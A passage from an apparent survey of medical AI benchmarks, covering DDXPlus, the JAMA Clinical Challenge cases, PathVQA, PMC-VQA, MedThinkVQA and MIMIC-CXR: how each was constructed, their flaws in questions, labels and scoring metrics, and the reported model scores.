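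Across the whole test set, BASD ranked the chosen disease first for 97.2% of patients when trained on single diseases, but its F1 against the lists was only 31.3%. Training on the lists raised its F1 to 83.7%.

A multiple-choice version like the one in *MDAgents* discards most of this. The model receives the findings without asking for them, chooses from a list of options and gets no credit for naming a dangerous alternative. DDXPlus grades each disease by severity, but even the original paper's measures treat all diseases as equally important.

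### DDXPlus scores since 2025

*H-DDx* tested 22 models in October 2025 on its sample of 730 cases. The models read the patient's complaint and the history of the illness, then, without extended reasoning, wrote five possible diagnoses in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether any of the five matched the patient's disease. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 83.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 3.7 (83.6%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (83.2%). GPT-4o scored 80.4% and GPT-5 78.3%, a difference within the margin of error of about three points. The weakest model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 60.8%.

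These scores are lower than AARLC's 99.2%, although each model had five attempts. The models had not trained on DDXPlus records and were not given the list of 49 diseases. Together they wrote 4,905 different diagnoses.

*H-DDx* also compares the models' lists with the rule-based ones and gives partial credit for near misses. It converts each diagnosis to a code in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases arranged as a tree, and adds all the broader categories above that code. It then calculates precision, recall and F1 on the enlarged sets. If the right answer is influenza, a guess of pneumonia earns some credit because both are in the same section of the respiratory disease chapter, while a guess of migraine earns none.

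Scores on this measure are low and close together, from 0.29 to 0.37. MediPhi, a small model with extra medical training, ranks second on this measure but 20th on five-guess accuracy. The scores are low partly because answers are limited to five diagnoses. One sample patient in the original paper has 19 diseases on her list, so even five correct guesses would give an ordinary F1 of only 0.42.

*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used DDXPlus as one of four sources for a benchmark of physician-checked cases. When the models were given the recorded findings and asked for a single decision, Claude Sonnet 4 diagnosed 94.6% of the DDXPlus cases correctly and GPT-4o 91.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 66.8% when it had to choose which examinations to order and when to stop, with a second AI model, trained on hospital records, generating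 the results.

On patients from the same dataset, Claude Sonnet 4 thus scored 94.6% with one answer in one study and 83.9% with five guesses in another. The studies used different cases, prompt information and judging methods, and the resulting gap is far larger than the one between first and third place in *H-DDx*.

These results predate the strongest current models. *KlinikeBench* (2026), which uses different cases, suggests that newer models still have the weakness that Qiu and colleagues found. In September 2026 it tested whether 31 models asked the necessary questions, ordered the required tests and reached the right diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed the required tests in only 44.1%, and fully solved 29.4% at the first attempt. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 87.4%, 39.3% and 24.3%. A benchmark that scored only the final diagnosis would put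 both models at about 90%.

### How the JAMA cases became a text benchmark

Each Clinical Challenge article in the JAMA journals gives doctors a case, usually with photographs or scans, and a question with four options. Clinicians then discuss why one option is right and the others are wrong. Chen and colleagues used a web crawler to collect 1,524 of these articles, published between July 2013 and October 2023. They kept the text, options, answer, discussion and medical specialty.

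The cases average 371 words, against 137 for a MedQA question, counting the answer options. They are spread unevenly across specialties, and psychiatry supplies only five. Ophthalmology supplies 378 and dermatology 255, together 42% of the set, so the average score depends heavily on those two specialties.

The licence does not allow Chen and colleagues to share the articles, so they released links and a download script. Each team has to rebuild the set itself, which helps explain why the number of JAMA cases varies between papers.

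Chen and colleagues' removal of the images matters more here than in the MedBullets questions, because doctors often recognise eye and skin diseases by sight. The paper's example is a woman in her 30s with red, scaly patches on her face and elsewhere. The four options are all fungal infections that differ mainly in how the fungus looks under a microscope, so the reader has to guess unless the text describes the biopsy, in which case the photograph adds little.

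Accuracy by specialty is only weak evidence of how much the missing images matter. Models did worse on surgery, ophthalmology and cardiology, and Chen and colleagues suspected that those cases depend more on the images. But models did relatively well on pathology, which depends on images at least as much. Perhaps the pathology articles describe their microscope images more fully in the text.

### Accuracy on the JAMA cases

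The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. Chen and colleagues ran each model once, asking it either to answer directly or to reason step by step first.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.7% | 50.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Meerkat 7B (medical) | 46.0% | 49.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.4% | 40.9% |
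| MedAlpaca 13B (medical) | 36.5% | 35.7% |

On the JAMA cases, GPT-4 scored 11 points lower than on four-option MedQA questions, and Meerkat 18 points lower. But GPT-4's score was about the same as its 66.2% on MedBullets. Chen and colleagues found this surprising, since the JAMA set contains hard published cases and MedBullets contains simulated exam questions. Llama 2 did better on the JAMA cases than on MedQA. Questions that are harder for doctors are evidently not always harder for models. The JAMA options may also be easier to tell apart than their rarity suggests.

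The newer *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do better when a search system adds passages from medical literature to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. (This Kim is not the lead author of *MDAgents*.) The test used 1,278 JAMA cases from eight specialties, again without images but with the figure captions, which can reveal part of what a picture shows.

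An ordinary search lowered accuracy on the JAMA cases by 0.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2.2 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models. An improved search, which rewrote the query and filtered out irrelevant passages, raised the first three models' accuracy by 5.0, 3.5 and 2.0 points, but GPT-5.4 still scored about a point lower than it did without search.

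Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already contain most of the information a search can find, so irrelevant passages do more harm than relevant ones do good. A search can also reinforce a wrong first guess. In one case about a child, the model's first guess was parvovirus, so it searched for that and never found the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the correct diagnosis.

Small models have improved as well. On 45 of these cases, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without search, although the margin of error on so few cases is about 14 points. Llama 2 70B, a much larger and older model, scored 44.4% on the 2024 set.

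### Grading the explanations

Chen and colleagues also used the clinicians' discussions to test whether models can explain an answer. They gave each model the question and the correct option, and asked why that option was right and the others wrong. Because the models were given the answer, the test doesn't show whether they would have chosen it themselves, or why.

They compared the explanations with the clinicians' using eleven automatic scores. Some count shared words, some use a language model to estimate similarity of meaning, and three use GPT-4o to give a mark out of five. The scores ranked the models differently. MedAlpaca, which mostly copied text from the question, came last on nearly every score but first on one for consistency with the input. PaLM 2 came first on two related scores, although its explanations tended to describe each option without saying why it was right or wrong.

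Human graders graded explanations for 30 MedBullets questions and for none of the JAMA cases. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in medicine or healthcare graded each explanation. GPT-4 scored higher than PaLM 2 on completeness, the number of the five options that the explanation properly dealt with (3.35 against 2.67). The two models were almost level on correctness (4.45 and 4.35 out of 5) and relevance (4.61 and 4.53).

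The automatic scores barely tracked the human ones. Of the 33 correlations that the paper reports for GPT-4's explanations, the highest was 0.32, and all eleven with completeness were negative. With only 30 questions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Only one did, and it was negative. Chen and colleagues found no automatic score that could replace a human reader, so their automatic scores for explanations of the JAMA cases, which no human graded, are weak evidence.

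### Typical invented patients and rare published ones

A good score on DDXPlus means that a model can match a list of findings to one of 49 diseases as a particular set of rules describes them. This skill is useful for sorting patients with a cough. But DDXPlus does not test whether the model could recognise other diseases, or diagnose a patient whose symptoms the rules cannot account for. One of the doctors who commented on the samples pointed out that a physician has to consider far more diseases.

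The JAMA cases test whether a model can recognise an unusual patient's disease when its name is one of four options. This is a large hint, because the hardest part of diagnosing a rare disease in practice is often thinking of it. In the free-text version of DDXPlus, the model must name the disease itself, but the patient is usually a textbook case.

Neither set can be used to measure how often a model would wrongly suspect a rare disease. Suppose a model flags a rare disease in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. If half the patients in a test have the disease, nine in ten of those flags are correct, but if one in 1,000 has it, fewer than one in 100 are. The JAMA journals choose cases for their difficulty, and DDXPlus inflates the frequency of rare diseases, so unusual diagnoses are correct far more often in both sets than they would be in a clinic.

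Kim, Sohn and colleagues also tested models on the records of 2,019 real dermatology consultations, without answer options. Dermatologists graded the models' suggested diagnoses for 40 of them. Without search, the first suggestion was appropriate in 55% of cases. At least one of the first three was appropriate in 72.5% of cases without search and 85% with the improved search. But the suggestions missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases, with or without the improved search.

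## Pathology images and journal figures: PathVQA and PMC-VQA

Unlike the JAMA benchmark, which dropped the photographs and scans from its cases, PathVQA and PMC-VQA keep their images and take their questions from the captions. Captions are an easy source of expert knowledge, because a pathologist or researcher has already described the picture. But caption writers often knew things that the picture doesn't show, which causes many of the faults in both datasets.

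### PathVQA: captions rearranged by grammar rules

He and colleagues wanted to know whether an AI system could pass the certification exam for US pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. The exam board publishes only a few sample questions, and commercial practice questions are expensive and copyrighted. So the team took 1,670 images from two pathology textbooks and 3,328 from the PEIR Digital Library, an online teaching collection.

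A program extracted the images from the textbook files and searched each page for text beginning with "Fig." or "Figure". If a page had several images, the program paired them with captions by their order on the page. The team then removed flow charts and portraits and corrected wrong pairings.

Another program split long caption sentences into short ones, labelled each word's part of speech and rearranged the words into questions. One of the paper's examples starts from the caption "microscopy shows coagulative necrosis of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels". Coagulative necrosis is a kind of tissue death, and thrombosed vessels are blocked by clots. The program can make three kinds of question from this sentence:

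- It moves the verb to the front ("does microscopy show coagulative necrosis...?"), and the answer is "yes".
- It replaces "coagulative necrosis" with a random phrase of the same grammatical type from another caption, and the answer is "no".
- It cuts out "coagulative necrosis" and adds a question word, which gives "what of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels does microscopy show?" The answer is the missing phrase.

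The last question is malformed. The caption describes two findings, dead bowel wall and clotted vessels, and the question runs them together.

The "no" questions have a different weakness, because the program chooses their findings at random. Another caption in the set mentions multi-faceted gallstones. If the program drew that phrase, the question would ask whether microscopy shows gallstones of the bowel wall, which can be answered "no" without the slide. A randomly chosen finding may also be present in the image, which would make the answer key wrong.

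Some of the paper's other example questions can't be answered from any image. The expected answer to "When are most scars gone?" is "after 1 year of abstinence". Another question is how the bone around the marrow space shows trabeculae (the thin struts inside bone), and the expected answer is a phrase about cells breaking down bone at the margins.

He and colleagues proofread all the questions and removed those that were too short or vague. They apparently kept revising the set, because *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (2020), a later paper on it, reports different counts for each question type. "Whose" questions fell from 202 to 9 and "when" questions from 285 to 51, while the total fell by only four, to 32,795. The test set had 6,012 questions in the first paper, but the yes/no and free-text halves that later studies use add up to 6,761, so the 2020 scores come from a different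 test than later scores.

PathVQA has 6.6 questions per image on average, often several from the same sentence. A model that misreads one image may get every question about it wrong, so the usual margin of error, which is calculated as if the questions were independent, is too narrow.

PathVQA's images are also more varied than its name suggests. Pathologists usually examine thin slices of tissue stained with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), but according to *Path-RAG*, only 1,127 of the 3,370 free-text test questions concern H&E images.

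### How PathVQA answers are scored

The score on the yes/no half is accuracy. For the free-text half, He and colleagues used three measures. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the key. F1 compares the words in the answer with those in the key, ignoring order, and averages the result over all questions. BLEU measures how many of the answer's words, or runs of two or three words, also occur in the key.

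Suppose the reference answer is "coagulative necrosis". The answer "coagulative necrosis, intestine" is correct, but it fails exact match and gets an F1 of 0.80. "Liquefactive necrosis", a different kind of tissue death, gets 0.50 because one of its two words matches. "Dead tissue" is correct but vague, and gets zero.

A PathVQA result can depend heavily on which half of the questions is scored and by which measure. He and colleagues' best model scored 68.2% on yes/no questions, but on open-ended questions it scored 2.9% by exact match and 24.0% by F1. Averaging yes/no accuracy with exact match would give about 36%. Any of these figures could appear in a table as "PathVQA". Kim and colleagues reported only the yes/no half.

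### PathVQA scores since 2020

The scores below are all for yes/no questions, so guessing would get 50%. The score for Dragonfly-Med, a medical model, comes from *How Well Can General Vision-Language Models Learn Medicine By Watching Public Educational Videos?* (2025). Those for BiasCareVL, BioMedGPT and Med-Flamingo, also medical models, come from *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026), with the first two calculated from the gaps it reports. The last row comes from *PathOPEN* (2026) by Naeem, Xu and colleagues, who also checked the quality of PathVQA's questions.

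| Reported | System | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best model of He and colleagues (earlier test set) | 68.2% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 with vision, zero-shot (50 questions) | 57.9% |
| 2024 | MDAgents, which can use several GPT-4 agents (50 questions) | 65.3% |
| 2025 | Dragonfly-Med | 90.6% |
| 2026 | Med-Flamingo (released in 2023) | 54.7% |
| 2026 | BioMedGPT | 88.0% |
| 2026 | BiasCareVL | 89.8% |
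| 2026 | Average of six small models, zero-shot (50 questions) | 55.0% |

Some scores are near 90%, and the rest are not far above guessing. Training probably explains most of the gap, because a model trained on thousands of PathVQA questions can learn the style of the captions and the kind of mismatch that marks a "no", while a general model has to rely on the image and its knowledge of pathology. The table does not show how well the largest general models of late 2026 would do, since GPT-4 is far behind them and the six small models have only four to eight billion parameters.

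Some of the gains from training may have little to do with pathology. In the 2025 study of educational videos, training on medical videos raised the PathVQA accuracy of a small model, Qwen2-VL 2B, by 107.4% in relative terms, but raised that of the larger 7B version by only 0.3%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the 2B model must have started below about 48%, which is worse than tossing a coin. A lack of knowledge alone would not usually produce so low a score. The study marked answers by matching text, so the untrained model may have lost points for answering in the wrong form.

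### What pathologists made of the questions

Naeem and colleagues first kept only the PathVQA images in which software detected more than ten cell nuclei, since these probably showed H&E-stained tissue. This left 1,241 of the 4,998 images. They then removed short questions, and free-text questions with short answers. The length rule removed 86% of the remaining free-text questions.

Five pathologists rated 612 free-text questions and 50 yes/no questions from the remaining questions. For the yes/no questions, they judged how much the answer depended on combining the question with the image. They could mark an item as impossible to rate if they couldn't understand the question or image, or if it gave no basis for a judgement. They did so for 17 of the 50 yes/no questions (34%) and in about 17% to 18% of the free-text ratings.

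The 34% is a rough figure. Its 95% interval would run from 22% to 48% even if the 50 questions were a random sample, but they were the first 50 that qualified. Each pathologist appears to have been given ten questions. One rated all ten, while another could not rate seven. They saw different questions, so this gap could come from the questions or the pathologists.

The team was also comparing PathVQA with its own new dataset. The rating sheets did not name the source of each question, but the new questions were more than twice as long on average, so raters could have guessed it. All 230 of the team's own yes/no items could be rated.

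Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the 90% scores. If 34% of the questions were unanswerable, a system that guessed on those and got everything else right would score 83%. At the lower end of the interval, 22%, it would score 89%. Systems scoring about 90% would have to be nearly perfect on the remaining questions, or get some unanswerable ones right from their wording. This is only suggestive, because a question rated impossible may still be answerable and the pathologists saw only a filtered subset. Asking the questions without their images would test directly whether systems can answer from the wording.

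### PMC-VQA: captions rewritten by ChatGPT

PMC-VQA takes its images from papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. About 80% are radiology images, and the rest include microscope slides and charts of signals. Zhang and colleagues started with 381,000 figures and their captions. They gave ChatGPT each caption, without the image, and asked for five questions with four answer options each. Their prompt required that each question be answerable from the caption, but this stage did not ensure that it could be answered from the image.

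They then filtered the questions in several steps.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's questions, after format checks | 1,497,808 |
| After removing those a text-only model could answer | 848,433 |
| After removing those that seemed unanswerable from the image | 226,946 |
| Random test set, unchecked | 50,000 |
| Test set checked by hand | 2,000 |

To filter out questions that could be answered from the text alone, the team trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model, on half of the questions with the images removed and had it answer the other half. They then swapped the halves. The model answered each question five times with the options shuffled, and the team discarded any question it got right at least three times. This removed 43% of the questions. One of them asked which type of MRI scan shows a high signal in swollen bone marrow, which a reader could know without seeing a scan.

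The filter removes some good questions and keeps some that can be answered without the image. A model guessing at random on each try would get at least three out of five right about 10% of the time, so the filter removed some good questions by chance. LLaMA-7B was also a weak model even in 2023, so a question it couldn't answer from text might be easy for a stronger one. Still, the filter seems to have worked for the models of its day, since GPT-4 got only 25.7% of the checked test questions right without the images.

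Many remaining questions depended on details that appear only in the caption, such as "How many patients were classified into the middle stage?" To find these, the team labelled 2,192 questions by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining questions, leaving about 227,000 on 149,000 images. It was wrong on 18% of the 440 labelled questions held back for testing, so a fair number of unanswerable questions must remain in the set.

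### Two PMC-VQA questions

One caption in the paper describes a brain MRI with bright areas that suggest mineral deposits in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. ChatGPT's question asks which imaging technique was used, with X-ray, MRI, CT and ultrasound as options. Answering it requires the image but is trivial for anyone who has seen a few scans, and the question doesn't test the abnormality that the figure was published to show.

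Another caption describes two kinds of heart scan in a 54-year-old man. The upper images show the left circumflex artery (LCX) and the lower ones the right coronary artery (RCA). The question asks which arteries appear at the top and bottom, but none of the four options gives the LCX and then the RCA. Option D has the right two arteries in reverse order. The answer key gives option A, "LAD and RCA", which names the wrong artery for the top images. Zhang and colleagues printed this as one of five sample questions and did not comment on the error. Five samples are too few to estimate an error rate, but this one shows that a question with no correct option could get past the automatic filters.

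### The checked and unchecked test sets

The team checked the smaller test set by hand for questions that could be answered from the image, plausible wrong options and good image quality. They estimated that over 80% of the questions were good enough to keep, so up to a fifth of the 50,000 unchecked questions may fail one of these checks.

The two sets gave similar scores in 2023. MedVInT, the best model in the paper's main comparison, scored 40.3% on the checked set and about a point less on the unchecked one. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of quality, but a weak model would show little difference anyway. If a fifth of the unchecked questions could only be answered by guessing, a model that scored 40% on the checked set would score 37% on the unchecked one, while a model that scored 65% would fall to 57%. Knowing which set a score comes from therefore matters more for stronger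 models.

### PMC-VQA scores since 2023

The 2025 scores in the next table come from *OctoMed* (2025). Ossowski, Zhang and colleagues trained its seven-billion-parameter model on more than eight million medical examples, some of them from PMC-VQA's training questions. The 2026 scores come from *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), which describes an even smaller model with extra training. Random guessing would score 25%.

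| Reported | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open-Flamingo, a general model | 26.4% |
| 2023 | MedVInT, trained on PMC-VQA | 40.3% |
| 2024 | GPT-4 with vision, zero-shot (50 questions) | 49.0% |
| 2024 | MDAgents (50 questions) | 56.4% |
| 2025 | MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 46.1% |
| 2025 | InternVL3.5 8B, a general model | 59.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 60.1% |
| 2025 | OctoMed 7B | 61.1% |
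| 2026 | Qwen3-VL 2B, zero-shot | 48.7% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-VL 4B, zero-shot | 53.9% |
| 2026 | LiteMedCoT-VL 2B | 64.9% |

The best of these scores, 64.9%, belongs to a model with only two billion parameters. Extra training raised its score about 16 points above that of the original Qwen3-VL 2B, a larger gain than came from doubling the model's size. *LiteMedCoT-VL* warns that the older published scores used different prompts and procedures. The same caution applies to the model's four-point lead over OctoMed, whose score comes from a different study. As with PathVQA, the table lacks the strongest general models of late 2026, which might well beat all of these.

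Specialised medical models do not always score well. MedGemma 27B scored lower than several general models less than a third of its size, and about 15 points lower than OctoMed.

Ossowski and colleagues also trained two copies of a model on the same 100,000 examples, one to write out its reasoning before answering and the other to answer at once. The copy that reasoned first scored 49.3% on PMC-VQA, and the other scored 33.9%. On a group of tasks that only required sorting images into categories, the copy that answered at once did slightly better (65.5% against 63.3%). This suggests that doing well on PMC-VQA depends on working through the options as well as seeing the image clearly.

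It is uncertain how much higher scores can go. GPT-4 scored 89.3% when Zhang and colleagues gave it the original captions instead of the images. They treat this as an upper bound, but it is only a rough one, because GPT-4 must have made some mistakes of its own and some of the remaining 11% may come from faulty questions or answer keys. Still, the captions contained the answers to most questions, so the 24-point gap between this score and the best one in the table is mostly due to the difficulty of getting the same information from the images.

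### Newer image sets

Several newer sets try to avoid questions made from captions. For PathOPEN, two pathologists chose 157 cases with 229 available images and wrote all the questions, including plausible wrong answers. Naeem and colleagues' six small models averaged 42.4% on its five-option questions, where guessing gets 20%, and 62.7% on its yes/no questions. The models' ranking depended on the format, with Patho-R1, a pathology model, placing first on multiple choice and fifth on free-text answers, but six models are too few to establish a pattern.

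*DALPHIN* (2026) compares AI systems with pathologists on images from several centres. On free-text questions, Google's Gemini did not differ significantly from pathologists at any level of expertise, while a GPT model scored below the experts on some measures. These measures compare an answer's wording with a reference answer, so they have the weaknesses described above for PathVQA.

Both older sets also ask about one figure at a time, whereas a radiologist usually compares several images of the same patient. *MedFrameQA* (2025) has 2,851 questions with two to five images each, taken from medical videos. Most of the ten models tested on it scored below 50%. An automated process generated the questions, though, and clinicians reviewed only some of them.

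*Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced MedThinkVQA, a benchmark built from cases that radiologists wrote for Eurorad, a peer-reviewed teaching collection. It has 8,067 cases with an average of 6.62 images each, and 720 of the cases form the test set. The model reads a short patient history, looks at all the images and chooses one of five diagnoses. The wrong options come from the radiologists' own lists of possible diagnoses, so a language model did not have to invent them.

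The team then removed several kinds of flawed test case:

- They dropped 137 cases in which the history gave away the diagnosis.
- They had four large language models answer from the text alone, and dropped 1,074 cases that all four got right. Four smaller models, which had extra training on the task, led them to drop another 180.
- They found that the correct answer was the longest option in more than half the cases, against an expected 20%. Models scored five to ten points higher on those cases, so the team removed some of them.

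The best models available to the team scored 57.2% (Claude Opus 4.6), 55.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 54.9% (GPT-5.2). With 720 questions, the margin of error is about 3.6 points, so these three are effectively tied. MedGemma 27B scored 31.8%. All of these models now have successors.

Yao and colleagues also tested where the models went wrong. When they added a radiologist's written summary of the images, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 42 points. When GPT-5 answered from its own description of the images, its accuracy fell by 7 to 9.5 points. Two medical experts checked 202 steps of reasoning from 50 cases and found errors in 44, about three-quarters of which involved misreading the images. The models could evidently reason from a good description but couldn't reliably produce one. Part of the 42-point gain may have come from hints in the summaries, because a radiologist who knows the diagnosis tends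 to mention the findings that point to it.

The filtering also makes MedThinkVQA scores lower than they would be on a random selection of cases. The team first removed cases that models could solve from the text. Then, if a case had too many wrong options, they preferred to keep the ones that had fooled another model, o4-mini. A score of 57% on the remaining cases does not mean that the model would misdiagnose 43% of a radiologist's patients.

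## Chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR

MIMIC-CXR is an archive of 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,827 studies, with the reports that radiologists wrote about them. A study is one examination, which may produce several images. The reports come from ordinary hospital work, unlike the captions behind PathVQA and PMC-VQA, which were written for readers of a textbook or a paper. All the patients came through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*).

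The archive contains no questions. Researchers have built several tests from it, and a column headed "MIMIC-CXR" in a results table may refer to any of them. Three are common:

| Test | What the model does | Source of the answer key | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding labels | Decides which of 14 labels apply to an X-ray | Software that searches the report for each finding | F1 |
| Report writing | Writes the radiologist's report | The original report | Word overlap, or agreement on findings |
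| MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Answers a question about an X-ray | Annotations of 500 test X-rays, which clinicians checked | Accuracy |

### Labels from reports

Johnson and colleagues labelled the reports with two programs. One came from *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced a similar archive from Stanford Hospital. This program searches each report for mentions of findings, including synonyms and abbreviations such as "ptx" for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It uses the surrounding words to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then combines the mentions into one label per finding. The 14 labels are 12 findings, "no finding" and "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. If the radiologist didn't mention a finding, its label stays blank.

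The programs work on the impression, a short summary that 83% of the reports have, and use the longer findings section only if there is no impression. A small abnormality that the radiologist described in the findings but left out of the impression therefore gets no label.

A radiologist labelled 687 reports by hand to check the software. The software was very good at spotting mentions of fluid around the lungs (F1 of 0.97) and poor at spotting mentions of a widened central chest (0.46). It also had trouble with mentions that the radiologist considered uncertain. For uncertain mentions of pneumonia, the CheXpert program's F1 was 0.47.

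Among 222,750 training studies, the software marked pneumonia as positive in 15,769, negative in 24,205 and uncertain in 17,789. Because there are more uncertain cases than positive ones, the answer key changes a lot depending on whether a test counts "uncertain" as yes, counts it as no or drops it. In nearly three-quarters of the studies, the software found no mention of pneumonia. If a test treats those as "no", most of its "no" answers come from reports that don't mention pneumonia. The radiologists consulted for *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating reports, complained that the "unmentioned" and "negative" categories overlap. More cautious radiologists may also choose "uncertain" where a colleague would choose "positive".

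The labelling software also makes plain mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the report of a lymphoma patient with a fever. The radiologist was asked to look for pneumonia and found "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the X-ray positive for pneumonia. For the same study, two board-certified radiologists reviewed a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and the Stanford archive and often disagreed with the labels.

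Better software would fix only some of this, because a label can match the report and still be wrong about the X-ray. The radiologist may have missed something or relied on information that isn't in the image. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) is an attempt to close the gap between report and image by predicting from the report what a radiologist would see in the X-ray.

### F1 when most patients don't have the finding

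Accuracy is a poor measure for rare findings. Suppose 41 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, about the rate in MIMIC-CXR. A model flags 50 of them, and 30 of those flags are correct. Its accuracy is 96.9%, but a model that flagged no X-rays would still reach 95.9%.

precision = 30 / 50 = 0.60

recall = 30 / 41 = 0.73

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.73 / (0.60 + 0.73) = 0.66

The model made 20 false alarms and missed 11 cases, so its accuracy is 96.9%. A model that never flags anything would miss all 41 cases and still be 95.9% accurate, but its F1 would be zero. With 14 labels, researchers must also choose how to combine the scores. Averaging the F1 of each label gives fractures (1.7% of studies) as much weight as fluid around the lungs (23%), while pooling all the decisions before calculating F1 gives common findings more weight.

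Answers can also be mostly "yes". *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports that 81% of the answers are "yes" in a sample of questions from PadChest, a Spanish archive, so the majority baseline is 81%. The baseline is only about 50% on the study's balanced sample of 98 MIMIC-CXR questions. A simple remedy for imbalance is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, because any constant answer scores 50% on it.

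### Models and radiologists on yes/no questions

*Why Text Prevails* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a strict version of the label test, in which a model must get every label right for a patient. GPT-4o did so for 38.0% of 200 patients when given the X-ray alone and 46.0% when given the report's findings instead.

Other researchers turn the labels into yes/no questions. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, assembled 2,548 of them from three sources: 1,400 from MIMIC-CXR labels, 452 about findings that radiologists had marked on the X-ray, and 696 that ask whether a sentence from a report fits the image. Always answering "no" scores 52.0% on the whole set. Five of their systems take both images and text:

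| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.0% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B (medical) | 58.2% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B (medical) | 47.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6% |

These averages combine very different kinds of questions. All 452 questions about marked findings have the answer "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 100% on them. On the questions about whether a finding is present, the highest balanced accuracy (68.5%) came from a much simpler system than the others. It has no language model, only a small classifier for each finding on top of a network trained on X-rays. The study tested only systems with openly available weights, so its results don't show what the strongest commercial models of late 2026 can do.

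Two board-certified radiologists read a balanced set of 200 cases and scored 86.0% and 82.0%. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, so the lower-scoring radiologist was nine points ahead of the best system. The true lead could be larger, because some of the radiologists' apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which software extracted from other radiologists' reports. The labels' error rate is uncertain, so it is unclear how much larger the lead is.

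### Scoring a written report

In the report-writing test, a model is given the X-ray and writes the findings or the impression. The easiest way to score the result is to count the words it shares with the radiologist's report, as BLEU and the word-level F1 from PathVQA do.

This can reward a dangerous error. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is a large left pneumothorax", which may need urgent treatment, and two models wrote the following:

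| Model's sentence | Words shared with the radiologist's six | Word-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no left pneumothorax" | 4 of 5 | 0.73 |
| "Extensive air in the left pleural space" | 1 of 7 | 0.15 |

The first sentence would lead a doctor to send home a patient with a collapsed lung, while the second describes the right condition in other words. Word overlap scores the first much higher because it gives "no" the same weight as "there". The problem is worse for whole reports, because much of a typical report is stock phrases about normal anatomy. A model that writes a normal report for every patient will therefore share many words with the reference.

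Measures based on clinical content compare findings instead. One common method runs labelling software on both reports and calculates F1 on the positive findings. If the radiologist's report mentions fluid around the lungs, a partly collapsed lung base and a pacemaker, and the model's report mentions the fluid, the pacemaker and pneumonia, two findings match. Precision and recall are both 2/3, so F1 is 0.67. The model that reported no pneumothorax would get no credit for that finding. RadGraph F1 is more detailed. A program extracts from each report the findings, the body parts and the links between them, and the score measures how many of these match, so it can penalise a model that puts a finding in the wrong place.

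The extraction errors described above also affect these scores, with errors now coming from two reports instead of one. The scores tend to weight all findings equally, so missing a pneumothorax lowers the score about as much as missing an old scar.

The reference report is also a problem because radiologists rarely look at an X-ray in isolation. In the lymphoma patient's report, the radiologist described an implanted catheter as "unchanged in position" and the abnormal outline of the central chest as unchanged. A model that sees only the new image can't detect whether anything has changed. It will lose marks for leaving out the comparison, and if it was trained on such reports, it may make one up.

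The 2026 paper *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* tried to remove this problem from its MIMIC-CXR test. It kept only studies with a single frontal image and used GPT-4o to delete phrases about earlier examinations, patient history and hospital conventions from the reports. This makes the test fairer but less like a radiologist's job, which can depend on noticing that a shadow has grown since last month. Two annotators, one of them a medical student, then compared the models' output with the cleaned reports. Their agreement of 0.9 indicates that people can judge consistently whether a text matches a report, but it doesn't show whether either text matches the X-ray.

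Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about report sentences test a more basic skill, recognising a false statement about an X-ray. In 576 of the 696 questions, the sentence contains a deliberate error, so always answering "no" would score 83%. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL had no better balanced accuracy than a language model that received no image, with differences of under one point. A model that can't tell a false sentence from a true one is unlikely to write reliable reports, although writing and checking are different tasks.

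### MIMIC-CXR-VQA

In their MDAgents comparison, Kim and colleagues use the name "MIMIC-CXR" for MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a question set that Bae, Kyung and colleagues (2023) introduced in *EHRXQA*. It has 377,391 questions, a number easily confused with the 377,110 X-rays in the MIMIC-CXR archive. Kim and colleagues use the X-ray count to describe the question set.

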